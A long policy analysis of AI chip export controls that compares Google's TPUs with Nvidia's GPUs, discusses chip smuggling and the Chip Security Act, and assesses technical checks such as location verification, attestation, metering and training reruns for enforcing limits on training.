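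In the same comments, Google asked the government to fund and modernize BIS, including by giving it AI tools to monitor supply chains and catch smugglers. This suggests that Google sees stronger enforcement as compatible with its business. Google also had little to lose by asking, because smugglers were moving other companies' chips.

Google has said much less about the bills that would affect TPUs directly. It appears to have taken no prominent public position on the Chip Security Act or the Remote Access Security Act, which covers cloud access. It may not object to them, or it may prefer to lobby in private, but in either case lawmakers can't count on its help.

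Google's practical advantage in cooperating comes from its business model, because it doesn't need a site check or location software for a chip in its own building. For the TPUs it has sold, it has published no counts, named none of its first on-site customers and described no inspection program. The monthly reports under the November rule will give BIS some figures, but only for American companies' shipments to five countries.

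### What each vendor stands to lose

A vendor is most likely to help when helping does little harm to its business. The table compares the commercial interests of four American designers of AI chips, including AMD and Amazon, which have received little attention so far. AMD sells GPUs much as Nvidia does. Amazon designs an accelerator called Trainium, which it mainly keeps in its own data centers and rents out, as Google long did with TPUs.

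| Vendor | Who mostly holds its chips | Chip sales in China to defend | Foreign business at risk from stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Customers | Yes | Sales to foreign clouds and server makers |
| AMD | Customers | Yes | Sales to foreign clouds and server makers |
| Google | Google | None known for TPUs | Cloud rentals abroad and, increasingly, TPU sales |
| Amazon | Amazon | None known for Trainium | Cloud rentals abroad |

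AMD competes with Nvidia but has much the same incentives, since it also gains when Washington allows sales to China. Amazon's position is closer to Google's, and its chips give officials another large supply that rarely leaves the custody of the company that designed it.

Google has an advantage as a partner on export controls because it sells no TPUs in China. If BIS tightens the limits on chips for China, Google has no inventory like Nvidia's H20s to write off and no Chinese TPU buyers asking it to negotiate conditions for them. But Google Cloud has reportedly offered Chinese companies remote access to Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. Google therefore has more to lose from controls on renting chips than from controls on shipping them, and officials should expect it to be less enthusiastic about rental controls.

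Location checks currently take Google little effort. A law requiring every designer to know where its chips are would make Nvidia track machines that pass through several sellers, while Google could locate most of its TPUs from its own maintenance records. Google could gain from such a law because it would burden Nvidia more, so it has a reason to support one. Lawmakers therefore have reason to check whether Google's preferred wording improves security or only benefits Google.

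This interest will weaken as Google sells more hardware. If distributors resell TPUs to clouds in several countries, Google will face the same questions as Nvidia about its customers' customers. Google also buys Nvidia GPUs for its cloud, which may make it reluctant to contradict Nvidia in public. Lawmakers who want Google's support for a tracking law are therefore more likely to get it now than in 2028.

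### How much dependence remains

Nvidia still dominates sales of AI chips, and the chips it has already sold will stay in use for years. Google's records cover only its own chips, so Google can't tell investigators where any of Nvidia's went. Suppose that, of every 100 accelerators in the hands of outside owners, Nvidia made 90, Google made two and other companies made eight. Even if Google answered every question, officials would still depend on Nvidia for information about 90 of the chips. If Google's count rose from two to ten, entirely at Nvidia's expense, they would still depend on Nvidia for 82.

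The imbalance is worse for smuggling, because smugglers mostly deal in chips that change hands. Google can account best for TPUs in its own data centers, where diversion is least likely. As Google sells more TPUs, its help will matter more, but its information about where they are will be less complete.

Refusals are also less useful when several vendors make them separately. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its private list in June 2025, but Commerce didn't put it on the public one until November 2026. In between, a rival that didn't know about Nvidia's decision could have sold Megaspeed chips, unless its own checks or another rule stopped it. Even Nvidia's customers may not have known. A government dealing with several vendors therefore needs to collect their private refusals and pass them on quickly.

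The reported fight over the H200 conditions also suggests that competition between vendors could weaken voluntary checks, since Nvidia considered one question about cloud customers important enough to threaten a deal. A rule for all vendors would remove that pressure, but BIS would then be relying on regulation instead of voluntary cooperation.

A second vendor helps most when lawmakers need to know whether a requirement is possible. Google's engineers understand chips, data-center networks and security well enough to judge whether a location check would work, no matter how many TPUs Google has sold. Engineers at Amazon and AMD could do the same. In 2025, an opinion like this might have saved the committee much of the six months it spent arguing against Nvidia's claims. Nvidia's optional software has since partly settled whether a location check would work, but lawmakers will face new questions,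 such as how easily an owner can fake a location.

One vendor's public support might also make a law easier to pass, because opponents could no longer claim that the whole industry considers it unworkable. But recent experience is discouraging. In late 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft backed it, while Google had taken no position. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill. In January BIS adopted a similar idea, requiring exporters to show that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders, but it did so as a condition of allowing those sales.

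The Megaspeed scandal has probably done more for chip tracking than any vendor has. The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, a second bill to tighten chip exports, now have support from both parties. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies like Megaspeed could hold sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A tracking law would reduce dependence on Nvidia's goodwill more than Google's sales can, because it would bind the company that made most of the chips.

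Even a cooperative vendor can't replace a government that is willing to act. By June 2025 Commerce had asked for Nvidia's records and sent agents to Megaspeed, and Nvidia had refused further sales. Commerce still took another 17 months to restrict Megaspeed, though several departments wanted it to move sooner, and a second vendor would not have shortened that delay.

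## Building checks into two kinds of chip

Congress can order chipmakers to track their products, but a tracking law achieves little if smugglers can easily fake the evidence. Researchers have proposed four technical checks. Location verification shows roughly where a chip is. Attestation shows that it is genuine and runs the expected software. Metering shows how much computing it has done, and rerunning a job shows whether the chip did what its owner declared. In April 2026 Ansari rated the readiness of each check on a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative".

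### Location by signal delay

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs the number with a secret key from its maker and sends it back, and the landmark checks the signature and the response time. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves the chip is near the landmark.

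If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way. Light covers about 300,000 kilometers a second in empty space, so the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.005 = 1,500 kilometers away. In optical fiber, light covers only about 200,000 kilometers a second, which lowers the limit to 1,000 kilometers. An inspector who wants to rule out cheating should use the 1,500-kilometer limit, because radio signals can travel faster than light in fiber.

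Slow equipment or a winding cable can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer. The method works best when the landmark is close to the chip and far from any forbidden country. Singapore is about 2,000 kilometers from Hainan, the nearest large part of China, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 13 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or on the mainland. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need an answer in under a millisecond to rule out China.

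Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That can distinguish Malaysia from China but not one warehouse from another. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years, and classes the software version as near-term.

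The weak point is the secret key. A smuggler who extracts it from a chip in Shenzhen can have a computer in Singapore answer for the chip. Without the key, the smuggler would have to relay the landmark's messages through Singapore to Shenzhen, and the extra delay would expose the relay. According to RAND research that Ansari cites, the security features of Nvidia's H100 were built for clouds that many customers share, and don't protect the chip from someone who physically holds it.

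Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's location from communication delay and from data the server reports about itself, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia originally described the software as opt-in, but on November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date. The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, a quarter of the number of TPUs Anthropic is buying outright.

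Thomas Kurian didn't mention a location check when he described the TPU systems Google sells. Google could probably add one, since the method needs only a protected key and some software. It already equips its own servers with Titan, a security chip it designed to verify a machine's startup software and give the machine an identity. If the racks it sells include Titan or something similar, they have much of the necessary hardware.

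### Attestation

According to Nvidia, attestation in Fleet Intelligence starts when a program on the server requests measurements of the GPU's firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The GPU signs the measurements with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service compares them with values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

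Fleet Intelligence can attest only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It monitors but can't attest the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200, the chip that US officials approved for sale to China. The H100, also a Hopper chip, has attestation hardware, so the limitation is in the service.

Nvidia publishes the code of the program on the server, so outsiders can read it, but they still depend on Nvidia for the reference values and the verdict. That dependence is reasonable for a customer checking whether a machine is faulty, but an inspector from a rival government would be trusting an American company to vouch for its own product.

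A pass also doesn't show what the chip is computing. To show that, the developer would have to run the job in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, and the hardware would have to sign a statement about the job. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that sealed computing on GPUs didn't yet support jobs spread over several GPUs. They expected Nvidia's next generation to add this, so newer chips may support such jobs. Ansari rates attestation for basic commercial purposes as near-term. Attesting a whole training job, or making attestation withstand a hostile state, still requires research.

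Google's closest counterpart is Private AI Compute, a service it introduced in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on TPUs for users' phones and other devices. The device checks the server's identity and software before it sends any data. NCC Group, a security firm that reviewed the service, found that it protected users well unless Google as an organization decided to expose their data. A treaty inspector would need protection in that case. Google also plans to offer the TPU 8tx for confidential work.

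A security researcher can test these protections on a GPU by buying one, opening it in a laboratory and trying to extract its key. When Google kept every TPU, outsiders could test only the software and services it let them reach. Selling TPUs makes it harder to know where they all are, but it also lets independent laboratories try physical attacks on them for the first time, if an owner lends them one.

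### Metering

A meter inside the chip would count the chip's operations, and an inspector could read the total. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter because an owner can access them through the firmware.

James Petrie has proposed a sturdier design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the logic it controls until it receives a new license. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this transistor budget is too small once designers add defenses against attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use.

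No working on-chip meter exists. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use. On that timeline, the meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034 if work began now. Nvidia would have to build them into GPUs, and Google and its design partners into TPUs.

The two companies' meters would also need a common unit. At its peak, an Ironwood performs about 4 × 10^20 operations a day on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on 16-bit numbers. A developer near a legal limit could argue about which total counts. A meter could multiply each total by the bit length of the numbers used, as the US export rules do for chip speed.

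Until such meters exist, inspectors would have to rely on the chip-hours in operators' records for both kinds of chip.

### Rerunning part of a job

Training a model means making many small adjustments to its weights. Under a method called proof-of-learning, the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data came next. An inspector picks some of the intervals between saves at random, starts from the saved weights, repeats the training on the same data and checks that the result matches the next saved copy.

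If a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 50 of them, an inspector who reruns 50 at random has more than a 90% chance of picking at least one false interval. The inspector has to repeat 5% of the original computation. For a frontier run of 10^26 operations, that would take a full Ironwood pod almost three days at its peak speed, or about eight days at 34% of peak.

The inspector also has to see the weights and the data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Ansari describes Yonadav Shavit's proposal that both sides agree on a neutral cluster for the rerun. The chips would regularly record a fingerprint of the weights they held, so a developer couldn't invent a history later. Ansari rates the method as requiring research.

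Differences in arithmetic make it harder to check a training run by repeating it on another kind of chip. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A TPU's systolic array and a GPU's matrix units may add in different orders, and their compilers divide the work differently. Over thousands of training steps, tiny differences can grow until a faithful rerun on the other chip no longer matches the original.

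An inspector could accept results that match only approximately, but a dishonest developer could then hide changes within the allowed margin. Rerunning TPU jobs on TPUs and GPU jobs on GPUs is simpler, but a neutral cluster would then need both kinds of chip.

Reruns can't reveal a job that a developer never declared. Metering can help, because the declared jobs should account for every operation the chips have performed. If the meters show 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the declared jobs account for 10^26, the developer has to explain the other 5 × 10^25.

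| Check | Ansari's rating | Nvidia GPUs | TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by delay | Near-term in software | Fleet Intelligence, soon compulsory for neoclouds outside the US | Not mentioned in Kurian's description of the systems Google sells |
| Attestation | Near-term for basic commercial use | Blackwell and Vera Rubin, through Nvidia's service | Private AI Compute, in Google's own data centers |
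| Metering | Requires R&D | Counters for finding faults | Google's records of chip-hours, for chips it operates |
| Rerun | Requires R&D | Needs a trusted GPU cluster | Needs a trusted TPU cluster |

### When Google holds the chip

Google doesn't need a location check to guard against theft from its own buildings, but one could help an outside inspector. If Google reports 50,000 TPUs at a site, the inspector can visit and count them, but without a check that outsiders can verify, the inspector has to take Google's word for what happens between visits. Attestation doesn't fully solve this when Google is also the developer, because Google would have made the chip, written the firmware and set the reference values for a machine that trains its own model. When Meta trains on Nvidia GPUs, the chip's maker and the model's developer are at least different companies.

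A TPU in a customer's building needs the same checks as a GPU. A neocloud in Norway with 2,000 Ironwoods presents the same problem as one with 2,000 Blackwells, except that Nvidia has already announced a tracking tool for the Blackwell customer.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks compulsory for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November 2026 the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.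 Congress hadn't yet released the text or passed the defense bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

Every published version defines the chips by export classification, not brand. The 2025 Senate bill covered integrated circuits under entry 3A090, according to the text on govinfo. In June 2026, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed a longer version that also covers computers containing such chips (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Ironwood falls under 3A090, so both versions cover it.

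Huizenga's version excludes microprocessors, such as central processing units, "that are not graphics processing units or similar products". A lawyer might argue that this excludes TPUs because they aren't GPUs, but it is hard to see what "similar products" would include if not the GPU's main rival. Eastland's sources describe only minimal changes to the bill, so the final text probably covers TPUs too.

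Huizenga's version leaves the choice of check to the Commerce Secretary, who could accept any of these:

- regular audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be,
- regular statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it still has all its chips,
- location checks by signal delay, in software or firmware,
- other methods that show with confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

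An American company that relies on its own statements must show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. Google could easily meet that condition in Singapore, and so could Microsoft for Nvidia GPUs in its own foreign data centers. For TPUs that it sells to a foreign neocloud, Google would probably need audits or a location check.

The bill is narrower than its supporters sometimes suggest. Huizenga's version doesn't apply to chips in the United States, so it wouldn't cover Anthropic's sites in New York, Texas and Louisiana or a Chinese company's rented TPUs in Iowa. It also doesn't tell the Secretary to require a kill switch or hardware changes. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says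 Nvidia told him privately that it could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

If the defense bill becomes law this month, the first requirements would be due by December 2027. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the original bill allowed only 180 days, and that stronger checks might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the bill provides for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections, which would give a smuggler time to move chips back before inspectors arrive. This is a fair criticism, although the Secretary could still order unannounced visits.

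Huizenga's version would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory, because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty. The record would leave out every chip that stayed in the United States, including many of Google's TPUs.

### Verifying a limit on training

Some researchers want governments to agree on a maximum size for training runs. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips, a worldwide chip registry, and controls on production and sales. A panel of experts would revise the maximum training size as better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the parts requiring new hardware aren't ready.

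By Ansari's ratings, metering, proof of training and off-switches in chips are among the checks a treaty needs most, and all three still require research. The methods that work today are mostly cloud records, power monitoring, export controls and physical inspection. Inspectors can count racks and read power meters in the same way for any brand of chip. But to know whether they have found all the TPUs, they would need Google's figures, which they could compare with delivery records from TSMC and Broadcom.

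Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution. A tamper-proof case would enclose each AI chip and a second, openly designed "guarantee processor." This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and monitor all data going in and out. Guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records to prove that a training run stayed under a limit, without revealing its exact size or the model. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its keys and could also destroy the chip.

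In principle, the same guarantee processor could work with GPUs and TPUs, so inspectors would have to trust only one design. But each Ironwood can exchange 1,200 gigabytes a second with its neighbors, and a guarantee processor would have to handle that traffic without slowing it. Ansari notes that no published work has established how much the processor would reduce performance. Any slowdown matters especially for TPUs, which depend on large networks. Putting several chips in one case would reduce the traffic passing through the processor.

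Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but warn that early ones may have to compromise on security. Ansari argues that the cases don't need to be unbreakable. A company will comply if cheating costs more than obeying. A government with a specialized laboratory could break into a few chips, but not secretly into thousands, so the cases mainly need to show inspectors evidence of tampering.

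A second architecture mostly means more work for inspectors. They would have to examine two sets of firmware and would need two clusters for reruns, and engineers who understand TPUs are harder to find outside Google. A cheating state could also choose the chip with the weaker checks. If a treaty covered a million chips, half of each kind, and someone found a way to fake the attestations of one kind, 500,000 chips would be open to cheating, far more than a frontier run needs.

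If someone discovered a flaw in one kind of chip, inspectors could order a halt on that kind and keep relying on the other while the flawed chip's maker fixed the problem. With only one architecture, they would have to distrust every chip at once. A second maker would also give governments an alternative if Nvidia refused to add a guarantee processor. They could restrict the largest clusters to TPUs that had one, provided Google agreed and could make enough of them.

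Inspectors could also use one designer's chips to check the other's. If they suspected that Google had altered the TPUs in a neutral cluster to approve false results, they could repeat part of the job on GPUs. Differences in rounding would make the comparison imprecise, but it should still expose a large lie. Because TSMC makes both chips, this check would not protect against sabotage at the factory, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states.

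A treaty that included China would need tools for checking more than one chip architecture even if TPUs didn't exist. Chinese laboratories increasingly use Huawei's Ascend chips, and Beijing is unlikely to accept Nvidia's or Google's word on what those chips have done, just as Washington is unlikely to accept Huawei's. Inspectors who had learned to check both GPUs and TPUs would at least know which of their methods depend on the chipmaker's help.
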